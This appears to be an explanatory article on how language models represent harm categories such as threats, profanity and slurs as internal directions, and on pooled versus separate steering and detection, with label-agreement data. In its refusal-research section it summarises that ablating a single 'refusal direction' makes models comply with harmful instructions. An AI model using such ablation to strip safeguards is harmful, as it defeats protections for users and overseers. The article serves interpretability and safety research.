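# Should harmful-output categories share one internal direction or be kept separate?

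## Harm categories, internal directions and three ways to combine them

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Many properties of the text, such as its sentiment or topic, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers, and developers can use such a direction to detect a property or to strengthen or weaken it. Harmful text complicates this because "harmful" covers threats, slurs, profanity, harassment and much else. A developer can use one direction for all of these, give each its own, or combine a shared direction with smaller corrections for each kind.

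Suppose an operator (a business that builds a product on someone else's model) runs a fiction-writing service. Its users write crime novels with characters who swear, and the operator wants to allow swearing but block threats. Its only control is a "toxicity" dial, which its supplier made by comparing all kinds of toxic text with harmless text. Turning the dial far enough to stop the threats would probably remove much of the swearing too, while leaving it low enough to keep the swearing may let some threats through. How bad this tradeoff is depends on how the model represents swearing and threats, which researchers can measure.

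The published rules for commercial models already treat these harms differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Avoiding swear words is a guideline, the weakest level, so a user can override it by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Gratuitous abuse of a person is off by default, but a user can explicitly ask for it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to be roasted. Hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, falls under a root rule that neither operators nor users can override, though the model may still discuss such material critically or for teaching. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers a case close to the fiction service. An operator may allow cursing and ask for violence in fiction, but by default the model must not manipulate users with threats, whatever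 the operator's instructions.

Moderation tools have offered both a single score and separate ones for years. Perspective API has a main Toxicity score, for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make someone leave a discussion, and separate scores for insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and others (*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). The service will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Each of those labels is a harm category, a named kind of harmful text or request. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort harmful content into four types in their survey *Guardians and Offenders* and warn that one message can belong to several. For example, a threat that contains a swear word is both a threat and profanity.

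### Finding a direction

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation and written *h* below. An activation usually has a few thousand entries, so *h* is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector *w* in the same space. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts lie along such directions, or in small groups of them.

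The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. The researcher collects activations from texts that have the property and from texts that lack it, averages each set and subtracts:

*w* = mean(*H*⁺) − mean(*H*⁻)

Here *H*⁺ is the set of activations from texts with the property, and *H*⁻ is the set from texts without it. The method needs little data. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32 prompts for each set. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that detect and steer concepts, used 72.

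Suppose each activation has only two entries, and the average activation is (1, 1) for harmless texts, (4, 2) for profane texts and (2, 4) for threatening texts. Subtracting the harmless average gives a profanity direction of (3, 1) and a threat direction of (1, 3).

A linear probe reaches a direction by another route. It is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

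The dot product *w* · *h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), maps any number *z* to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for texts with the property and low for the rest, and the trained *w* is the direction.

The two methods can give different directions. A difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, including incidental differences in length and topic. A probe puts weight on whatever separates the sets best, which may have little to do with harm. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained one probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful question, with ten prompts per kind. The words that scored highest on the employment-scam probe at one layer included "culprit", which makes some sense,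 but also "priority", "website" and "top".

With either method, the type of direction depends on the examples chosen. Using only profane texts as positive examples produces a category direction for profanity, while combining texts from every harm category produces a pooled direction.

### Detecting, steering and ablating

To detect a property, the developer computes the score *h* · *w* and flags the text when the score passes a threshold. Each token has its own score, and Wu and colleagues' benchmark uses the highest one in the text.

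Steering changes the activation while the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

The new activation is *h*′, and the number α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the output towards the property and a negative α pushes it away. The toxicity dial in the opening example is an α.

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

where *r* is *w* rescaled to length 1, so that *h* · *r* is the amount of the activation lying along it. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation takes out however much is there. Researchers use it mainly as a test: if a behaviour disappears once a direction is gone, the behaviour depended on that direction, or on something bound up with it.

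Prompting is sometimes a better tool for an operator than internal directions. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it steered models better than every activation-based method. Directions are appealing for monitoring a model from the inside and for controlling it without depending on the wording of an instruction, which a determined user may persuade the model to ignore.

Comparing two directions calls for a measure of how far they point the same way. The usual one is cosine similarity:

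cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

with *u* and *v* the two directions and ‖*u*‖ and ‖*v*‖ their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The invented profanity and threat directions have a cosine of 0.6. In a space of thousands of dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so 0.6 would be a lot of overlap, even though the directions are plainly not the same.

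This overlap is one source of leakage, which occurs when acting on one harm category changes another category or harmless text. In the invented case, ablating the profanity direction also removes the part of the threat direction that lies along it, leaving a remainder with 80% of the original length. This would unintentionally weaken the signal available to a threat detector.

Several directions span a subspace, the set of all vectors made by scaling those directions and adding them. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) treats toxicity as a subspace containing several distinct toxic directions.

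A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks each activation into a large number of features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. Researchers don't have to choose the harm categories beforehand, because they label the features after training. They disagree about whether these features work well for controlling a model's output. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform the simple baselines.

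### The three designs

**One pooled direction.** For example, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains its probes on a model's replies to toxic prompts. An automatic classifier scores each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1, and any score of 0.5 or above counts as toxic. A threat and a string of swear words that both reach 0.5 get the same label, so the probes aren't trained to distinguish them. This design takes little compute and has only one strength to tune, but it leaves the fiction service with the same single control it started with.

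**Separate category directions, with a rule for choosing among them.** The fiction service could suppress threats and leave profanity alone, to the extent that the two directions do not overlap. But it would need a rule for deciding which direction applies to a given text, and how strongly. For detection, Shah and colleagues take the highest of their 55 probe scores, so a high score from any one probe is enough to flag a text. If each probe wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and the errors were independent, about 42% of harmless texts would be flagged. Real probes make correlated errors, so the true figure would be lower, but adding probes without changing the thresholds can only add false alarms.

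For steering, *DAPI* (2025) selects a category's probe vector during generation and adjusts its strength as the text develops. Work on image generators gives some idea of how much the selection rule matters. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) compares a single global safety vector with a set of category vectors under two rules, an "oracle" that applies the right category and a uniform rule that weights all categories equally. The oracle typically suppressed unsafe images most strongly while keeping the match between image and prompt about the same, and equal weighting gave a more moderate result. A deployed system would have to rely on a classifier that sometimes picks the wrong category, which reduces the benefit of separate directions.

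**A shared component plus category-specific parts.** This design splits each category direction in two:

*w*_c = *a*_c *g* + *q*_c

Here *w*_c is the direction for category c, *g* is the shared direction, *a*_c is a number giving how much of *g* is in *w*_c, and *q*_c is the remainder, perpendicular to *g*. In the invented example, the shared part is (2, 2) for both categories, and the remainder is (1, −1) for profanity and (−1, 1) for threats.

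If *g* is a combination of the category directions, as it is here, the split doesn't let a developer make any shift that wasn't already possible with the original directions. But it does let developers use examples from every category to estimate the shared part, which helps when some categories have very few. They can also use *g* for a new kind of harm that has no direction of its own.

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) tests a version of this, with a general-harm direction and category remainders perpendicular to it. The remainders had their own effects on refusal, so the general direction did not account for everything. However, steering along a remainder at one layer usually made later layers line up more with the general-harm direction, even though the two were perpendicular at the steered layer. Later layers can mix signals that are separate at an earlier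 layer, so making two directions perpendicular does not guarantee that steering one leaves the other unchanged.

### Abusive wording, harmful requests and refusals

Experiments on "harmfulness" measure at least three different things, often under the same category names: abusive wording in the model's output, the harmfulness of the user's request, and whether the model refuses. A polite question about how to poison a neighbour's dog is harmful but contains no abusive words, and a harmless request for a foul-mouthed pirate can produce abusive output. A model may also answer the question about the dog and refuse to write the pirate.

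That last mistake, refusing a harmless request, is called over-refusal. It is usually measured as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A model that refused everything would block every harmful request but have an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither figure is very informative alone.

The sources differ in which of the three they study. The probes in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* use activations recorded as the model writes its own replies, so they concern wording. Shah and colleagues' "racial hate" probe is trained on questions a user might ask. Such a question is different from a slur in a model's reply, even if a moderator would put both in the same category.

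The case for a single direction comes from research on refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction controlled refusal in each. Removing it made the models refuse harmful instructions less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The result was influential, partly because the intervention is simple. Later work has qualified it. Joad and colleagues, for instance, find that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, though steering along any of them has much the same effect on how often a model refuses.

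Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that harmfulness has its own direction, distinct from the refusal direction that many readers had taken to represent both. They compute the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. To tell the two apart, they append a question to a harmless instruction asking whether it could cause harm, and the model answers "No" or "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction flips the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly leaves it at "No".

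The test is imperfect. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the test may be weak evidence about real refusals. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a name for what the direction does, which is to draw out refusal words in a rather shallow way. *HARC* (2026) also supports the broader separation. It finds that harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in some layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and reports the same structure in five model families.

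The distinction between harmfulness and refusal directions matters for harm categories because the two may call for different designs. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent across categories. A direction pooled across categories could therefore be adequate for making a model refuse but poor at distinguishing a threat from a slur.

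## What merging categories does to a direction: the arithmetic

How well a pooled direction represents a harm category depends on the category's share of the examples and how closely the category directions align. A developer can calculate this from the example counts and the cosines between the category directions.

The derivation starts from the difference in means, which *Selective Steering* (2026) calls the most established way to build a steering vector. Let μ₀ be the average activation on harmless texts and μ_k the average on texts of category k, so that the category direction is *w*_k = μ_k − μ₀. Now put all the harmful texts in one pile. If category k makes up a share *p*_k of the pile, the average of the whole pile is Σ *p*_k μ_k. The shares add up to 1, so subtracting the harmless average gives

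*w*_pooled = Σ *p*_k μ_k − μ₀ = Σ *p*_k *w*_k

The pooled direction is the average of the category directions, weighted by their share of the data. If the category directions all have the same length, that length only rescales the result, and unit vectors *u*_k can stand in for them:

*m* = Σ *p*_k *u*_k

Writing *c*_jk for the cosine between categories j and k, the cosine of the pooled direction with category j is

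cos(*m*, *u*_j) = (Σ_k *p*_k *c*_jk) / ‖*m*‖, with ‖*m*‖² = Σ_j Σ_k *p*_j *p*_k *c*_jk

Category j's own examples contribute only *p*_j to the sum in the numerator. The rest comes from the category's similarity to other categories, so a rare category is reflected in the pooled direction mostly to the extent that it resembles the common ones.

When K categories have equal shares and every pair has the same cosine *c*, the formula simplifies to √((1 + (K − 1)*c*)/K). Four perpendicular categories would each have a cosine of 0.5 with their average, and 55 perpendicular categories only 0.13. If every pair had a cosine of 0.4, each category's cosine with the average would never fall below 0.63, however many were pooled, so pooling does the most damage to categories that have little in common.

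### A worked example

*DAPI*, the method that selects among category probes while a model writes, provides real inputs. Its training data are Wikipedia discussion comments that human raters labelled for toxicity, and its probes come from GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards. The "obscene" label is the nearest of its categories to profanity. These are the cosines between its probes:

| | Insult | Obscene | Identity hate | Threat |
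|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1 | 0.756 | 0.438 | 0.251 |
| Obscene | 0.756 | 1 | 0.324 | 0.181 |
| Identity hate | 0.438 | 0.324 | 1 | 0.341 |
| Threat | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.341 | 1 |

The data contain 7,877 insults, 8,449 obscene comments, 1,405 cases of identity hate and 478 threats. For threats, the top of the formula is

0.433 × 0.251 + 0.464 × 0.181 + 0.077 × 0.341 + 0.026 × 1 = 0.245

Dividing 0.245 by the length of *m*, 0.881, gives a cosine of 0.28. Threats contribute only 0.026 of the 0.245, so nearly nine-tenths of the pooled direction's alignment with threats comes from the resemblance between threats and other kinds of abuse.

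The next table gives the same calculation for all four categories, then repeats it with equal weights. The last column has each category's cosine with a direction for threats alone.

| Category | Share of labels | Pooled by count | Pooled with equal weights | Threat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 43% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Obscene | 46% | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Identity hate | 8% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
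| Threat | 3% | 0.28 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Rebalancing recovers much of what merging loses. The cosine for threats more than doubles, and the cosines for the two common categories stay reasonably high. Rebalancing is also easy and needs no new data, because a developer can average the four category averages instead of all the comments. Some researchers compute a difference in means from a few dozen examples, far fewer than the 478 threats.

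*DAPI* also has a fifth probe, for 5,707 toxic comments that fit none of the four categories. Adding it to the count-weighted pool barely changes the result for threats, which becomes 0.27.

A category's share of the examples matters in this way only when the categories are pooled. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) built separate vectors for emotions from a dataset with very uneven counts. Fear was rare but easy to steer, while surprise was more common but hard to steer. Having few examples can make a category's separate direction noisier, but more common categories don't outweigh it.

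### Why rebalancing does not give the operator a threshold

The operator of the fiction service wants to block threats and allow swearing. If an ordinary text of category k shifts the activation by one unit along *u*_k, its score on a direction, measured from the harmless average, is the cosine in the table. On the count-weighted scale, an ordinary threat scores 0.28 and an ordinary obscene text 0.93, so any threshold low enough to catch the threat also catches the obscene text. With equal weights the scores are closer, at 0.61 and 0.77, but the obscene text still scores higher. A threat would have to be about 3.3 times as strong as the obscene text to outscore it on the count-weighted scale, and about 1.3 times as strong on the equal-weighted one.

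The order reverses on the threat direction, where threats score 1.00 and obscenity scores 0.18. A threshold of 0.5 would catch an ordinary threat and let through obscene text up to about 2.8 times ordinary strength. Identity hate, at 0.34, would be the most likely false alarm.

A developer could give threats still more weight in the pooled direction. If the other three categories split the rest equally, threats overtake obscenity once they carry more than about 35% of the weight. But the result is a threat direction diluted with insults and obscenity, and the developer will need different weights to pick out slurs.

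### What separation costs

When two directions overlap, subtracting α*u*_j from an activation also lowers its score on *u*_k by α*c*_jk. In the worked example, lowering the threat score by one unit along the threat direction lowers the obscenity score by 0.18. Doing the same for insults lowers the obscenity score by 0.76, so separate insult and obscenity directions would be little help to an operator who wanted to suppress insults and keep the swearing.

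Pooled directions do worse on the operator's problem. Lowering the threat score by one unit requires a push of 3.6 units along the count-weighted direction, which also lowers the obscenity score by 3.3 units. Along the equal-weighted direction, it requires a push of 1.7 units, which lowers the obscenity score by 1.3.

An obvious remedy is to make the category directions perpendicular. If a developer removes from the threat direction everything that lies along the other three, 93% of its length remains, and a slightly stronger push then lowers the threat score without changing the other scores. The same operation leaves only 62% of the insult direction, because it removes more from categories that overlap more with the others. A detector built on the remainder cannot use what insults share with the other categories.

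Training shows the same pattern. *DAPI* penalizes similarity between its probes, which cut the cosine between obscenity and threats from 0.181 to 0.010. The cosine between insults and obscenity only fell from 0.756 to 0.705.

Another drawback of removing a shared component from every direction is that the remainders can oppose each other. In the previous section's invented example, the remainders for profanity and threats, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are exact opposites, so pushing away from one means pushing towards the other. When the shared part is the plain average, the remainders sum to zero, so on balance they point away from each other, however many categories there are.

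*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) reports this problem with emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. The directions for angry, happy and surprised speech overlapped so much that steering towards anger produced speech that a classifier scored as more happy than angry. Its anger score was 26% of the score for real angry recordings. Removing half of the main direction that the emotions shared raised the anger score to 40%, but removing all of it lowered the score to 2% and changed the cosine between the angry and happy directions from 0.69 to −0.56. For surprise, removing even half lowered the score from 30% to 10%. The shared component caused confusion between the emotions, but it also produced much of the steering effect. How much of it to keep seems to depend on the category, and the simple arithmetic does not predict this.

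### How far to trust the numbers

The worked example assumes equal lengths, clean labels and linear effects.

The assumption of equal lengths matters least for the pooled cosines. If the threat direction were twice as long as the others, threats would count double in the average, but their cosine with the count-weighted direction would rise only from 0.28 to 0.31. Length matters more when setting steering strength. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows a classifier's vector that points roughly the right way but is much shorter than the ideal one, so the same α can steer by different amounts with different methods.

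The labels overlap. *DAPI*'s data include 15,294 toxic comments. Excluding the 5,707 in the "other" group leaves roughly 9,600, which have 18,209 labels between them, or nearly two each. A comment with two labels counts twice in the shares above but would count only once in an actual merged dataset. Comments that are both insulting and obscene may also account for some of the 0.756.

The derivation uses differences in means, but the cosines come from the weights of a classifier trained to tell the categories apart. Subtracting the mean for harmless text from each category's mean keeps whatever sets all the categories apart from harmless text. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts and found that vectors computed against a single baseline share a large component. Harm directions computed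 from differences in means would probably overlap more than the table suggests, in which case pooling would lose less.

A cosine is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Kuli built each emotion direction twice, from different speakers. The two versions of "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". Without a similar repeat for insults, we can't easily tell whether 0.756 is a large overlap or an almost complete one.

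Even an accurate cosine can be a poor guide to detection. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, trained probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They then checked whether the cosine between two probes predicted how well one would work on the other's data. Depending on the model, layer and subject, the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72% of the variation. A weighted version explained at least 93%:

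cos_Σ(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / (√(*u*ᵀΣ*u*) √(*v*ᵀΣ*v*))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test data, which measures how much the activations vary along each direction and which directions vary together. Activations hardly vary along many directions, and overlap there makes no difference to a probe's scores. The weighted cosine is therefore the better measure for a developer choosing between pooled and separate detectors, although it needs labelled data from each category. It also works less well for differences in means, where it explained 79%.

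For steering, the most doubtful assumption is that effects are linear, because later layers can mix perpendicular directions, as they did with the harm remainders in the previous section. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same with perpendicular refusal directions. A direction that detects a concept may also have little effect when used to produce it. Gangloff compared each concept's vector with the direction that most raises the probability of the concept's name, and the two were almost perpendicular for mathematical concepts. For emotions, the cosine between them was several times larger but still under 0.1.

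### Concepts in a hierarchy

Harm categories form a rough hierarchy, since every threat is harmful but not everything harmful is a threat. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what geometry a hierarchy should have. They require that adding a concept's vector raises the probability of that concept and leaves the balance among its subtypes alone. Adding the "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. From this they prove that the parent's vector ℓ is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent:

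ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal)

A child category's vector is therefore its parent's vector plus a perpendicular component specific to the child. The vectors for siblings such as mammal and bird have a substantial cosine similarity because both include the parent's vector.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B, with categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. Pushing from "plant" towards "animal" shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average. The average shift between mammal and reptile words was −0.06, although individual word pairs varied by more than that. If harm categories follow the same pattern, the natural design has a shared component, with the general-harm vector as parent and a perpendicular refinement for each category. Park and colleagues give similar advice for sparse autoencoders, where a parent plus differences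 should separate cleanly but the category vectors themselves are hard to disentangle.

If the four categories in the worked example had one shared component and nothing else in common, splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the two cosines would give the same number for every split. Insult–identity times obscene–threat gives 0.079, and insult–threat times obscene–identity gives 0.081, but insult–obscene times identity–threat gives 0.258. A tree with two branches would produce this pattern, with insults and obscenity on one branch and identity hate and threats on the other. The match could be luck, since there are only four categories and one small model, but it is some evidence against a single general-harm direction accounting for all the overlap.

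*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* questions whether perpendicular refinements mean much, arguing that the pattern appears practically everywhere, including places where it should not. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and added several. The pattern disappeared when the parent was a random concept. With shuffled word vectors, it persisted when the parent's examples included the child's but disappeared when the two sets of examples were sampled separately. With the real word vectors, the pattern remained even when the sets were sampled separately.

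This matters for anyone who looks for a hierarchy of harms, because a pooled direction normally includes every category's examples. In the worked example, the equal-weighted direction has cosines between −0.16 and 0.18 with the four differences *u*_k − *m*. These small cosines are weak evidence for the theory, because the dot products behind them average to zero for any set of categories when *m* is the mean of the *u*_k. A fair test would estimate the general direction and the category directions from separate texts.

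The theorem also covers only the final layer and concepts that single words can express. Gangloff applied the same estimator to mathematical concepts that whole texts describe and did not find the perpendicular pattern. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found hierarchies in the middle layers of four models too, but places, people, organisations and other domains each had their own low-dimensional subspace. Their method was also much better at identifying a concept's parent from the activations than at changing the model's answer. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the success rates were 80% and 12%.

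*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the geometry. Words that are close in a hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text, and Nava and Wyart prove that this alone produces directions that split the hierarchy from coarse to fine. For example, one direction separates animals from plants, and later ones separate birds from fish. The refinements are only approximately perpendicular. On this account, a hierarchy of harm directions could reflect which abusive words people use together, and it would not guarantee that a developer can steer the categories independently.

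### Features that need more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) showed that some concepts need more than the one direction assumed for each category so far. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and the models use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Moving the activation to another day's position on the circle changed the answer accordingly. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle average to its centre, so a merged "weekday" direction contains no information about which day it is.

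Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Dog breeds fail this test because a dog of one breed is not also of another, so separate directions describe them well enough. Harm categories fall somewhere between dog breeds and weekdays. Threats and profanity often occur together, so they do not exclude each other, and they are unlikely to be fully independent. But they have no apparent order like that of the weekdays. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable irreducible features and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

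A category can also occupy several dimensions without forming a circle. Threats of violence and threats to publish private photographs may have partly different directions. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) treats each concept as a subspace and combines concepts with logical operations such as AND and AND-NOT. In a small Gemma model, the subspaces for sentiment and politics had an overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.53 for abortion and LGBTQ rights. The fiction service would use "threat AND-NOT profanity", which again works best if the two subspaces overlap little.

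## How far people and moderation systems tell the categories apart

A developer who wants a direction for threats first needs texts that people have labelled as threats. Mistakes in those labels carry over into the direction, but some do more damage than others. Suppose a fraction ε of the comments in the threat pile are really something else. By the arithmetic of the previous section, the direction becomes

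*w*_observed = (1 − ε) *w*_threat + ε *w*_other

If the mislabelled comments are ordinary harmless ones, *w*_other is about zero, so the direction gets shorter but still points the same way. If they are insults, the direction turns towards the insult direction. Random labelling errors therefore matter less than consistently confusing two categories.

Labels are evidence only about how people and policies categorize harms. A model could have separate directions for two harms that raters confuse, or one direction for harms that raters easily distinguish, so the only way to find out is to measure the model itself.

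### Labels that occur together

The best-known labelled data come from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (2018), van Aken, Risch and colleagues analysed the full set of 223,549 Wikipedia comments. The previous section's worked example took its counts from part of this set. Raters could give a comment any combination of six labels, and 22,468 comments have at least one. The labels are toxic (21,384 comments), obscene (12,140), insult (11,304), identity hate (2,117), severely toxic (1,962) and threat (689), an average of 2.2 labels per labelled comment.

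*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) describes the four specific labels as sub-labels of "toxic" and "severe toxic". The counts don't quite fit that hierarchy, since 1,084 comments have another label but not "toxic".

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment but published no official definitions of the six labels, so later researchers wrote their own. The definitions in *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021), a study of YouTube comments, help explain why the labels overlap. A comment is obscene if it contains offensive words, an insult if it uses them against a person, and identity hate if it uses them to stereotype people by race, colour or ethnicity. The same swear word can therefore appear in all three categories, and which labels apply depends on the target. For threats, however, the annotators did not require offensive language.

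*Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) gives overlap counts for 7,459 toxic comments with similar labels. Each row below shows what share of one category's comments also had another label.

| | Also insult | Also obscene | Also identity attack | Also threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult (2,244) | | 67% | 95% | 1% |
| Obscene (1,590) | 95% | | 91% | 1% |
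| Identity attack (4,494) | 48% | 32% | | 1% |
| Threat (28) | 89% | 82% | 96% | |

A direction for obscenity computed from these comments would come almost entirely from insults. The developer could instead use only the 78 obscene comments that are not insults, which are enough for a difference in means, but only three of the 28 threats are not also insults. A perfect insult filter would therefore catch 25 of the threats, while a perfect threat filter would catch about 1% of the insults. Identity attacks are unusually common in these comments because of their subject. In the Wikipedia data, identity hate is less than a fifth as common as insults.

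Classifiers can learn a category even when it overlaps with others. Van Aken and colleagues trained several classifiers on the Wikipedia data and measured them by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. One network scored 0.73 on threats and 0.78 on average across all six labels, although threats make up only 0.3% of the comments. But the predictions of two different kinds of network were less correlated for threats (0.65) than on average (0.85), so which threats get caught depends a good deal on the classifier.

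### How well raters agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the observed rate of agreement and *p*_e the rate expected by chance. The correction matters most for rare harms. If two raters each marked 0.3% of comments as threats at random, they would agree on 99.4% of comments but have a kappa of about zero.

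Raters often agree only modestly on broad labels. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects several earlier figures. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.5 for the "toxic" label on Wikipedia comments and 0.38 for hate speech, even though the hate speech raters were researchers who knew the definition. Kappa, a related measure, was only 0.25 for ratings of tweets on a four-point toxicity scale.

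Annotators agree more on some categories than on others. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four annotators labelled the same 158 song segments. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.84 for profanity, 0.67 for misogyny, 0.64 for violence and 0.65 for toxicity overall. They agreed less on how severe the content was (0.57) than on whether it was toxic. Profanity may be easiest because annotators can recognise it mostly from the vocabulary. The sample is small and song lyrics are unusual text, so the ranking is probably more useful than the exact values.

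Written criteria help annotators agree. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports only moderate agreement on toxic language without such criteria, and near-perfect agreement between some pairs of annotators with them. High agreement may therefore reflect a clear policy more than a natural boundary between harms. Two companies with different criteria could each get consistent labels but end up with different internal directions for threats.

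Errors in the labels also distort measurements of classifiers. Van Aken and colleagues read 200 comments that were false alarms by their combined classifier, according to the labels, and 200 that were misses. They doubted the label in 53% of the false alarms and 23% of the misses. Where they accepted the label, 60% of the false alarms contained swear words and half of the misses contained no common swear or hate word. The classifier was partly detecting profanity, and any pooled toxicity direction trained on similar data could do the same.

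Language models also have trouble telling the categories apart. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) asked 17 models, all now dated, to choose one label for each comment from a list that included harassment, offensive and violence. For the identity "politician", GPT-4o Mini agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.42. Part of the difficulty is that only one label is allowed per comment. For example, the human label for a comment demanding that a man be beaten with shoes is "violence", but the comment is also offensive and arguably harassment.

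### Where slurs belong

A slur is a derogatory word for members of a group. It resembles profanity as vocabulary. It is identity hate when someone shouts it at a stranger, and harassment when someone sends it repeatedly to one person. Members of the group may also use it among themselves in a friendly way, which linguists call reclaimed use.

Published schemes disagree about where slurs belong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) defines the six Jigsaw labels for a language model to apply, and puts slurs under identity hate and profanity under obscene. Zhang and colleagues group slurs with profanity as explicit toxic content, but their survey also lists an older definition of offensive language that covers slurs, threats and profanity.

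A word from a hate speech lexicon is weak evidence that a tweet is hate speech. Van Aken and colleagues also used a set of 24,783 tweets that other researchers had collected by searching for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech. Raters judged 6% of the tweets to be hate speech, 77% to be merely offensive and 17% to be neither. The lexicon contains words that are not slurs, so these are not rates for slurs.

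Toxicity labels depend heavily on the context that raters imagine. For *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five researchers relabelled 100 samples from each of three toxicity datasets under different assumptions about context. The majority labels changed with the assumption, and no version fully matched the original labels. The rater's own background matters too. According to *Modeling subjectivity*, African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments in one large dataset to be more toxic than a control group did, although reclaimed use might suggest that they would judge some comments less toxic.

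A developer who wants to detect hateful uses of a slur could include reclaimed and quoted uses among the harmless examples. The slur would then appear in both the harmful and harmless sets, and much of its contribution would cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If the harmless examples were ordinary text instead, the direction would probably respond to the slur itself, even in a novel or a discussion of racism.

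### A single scale for hate speech

Some researchers argue that many of these labels measure one underlying quantity. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 people rate 50,070 social media comments on ten items, including respect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. They combined the ratings with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that places exam questions and students on the same scale:

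log(*p*_nijk / *p*_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that rater *j* gives comment *n* the rating *k* on item *i*, rather than the next lower rating. On the right, θ_n is the comment's hate score, δ_i is the difficulty of the item, α_j is how reluctant the rater is to give high ratings, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching rating *k*. A comment needs a much higher hate score before raters are likely to say it supports genocide (difficulty 3.11) than before they are likely to call it insulting (−0.94).

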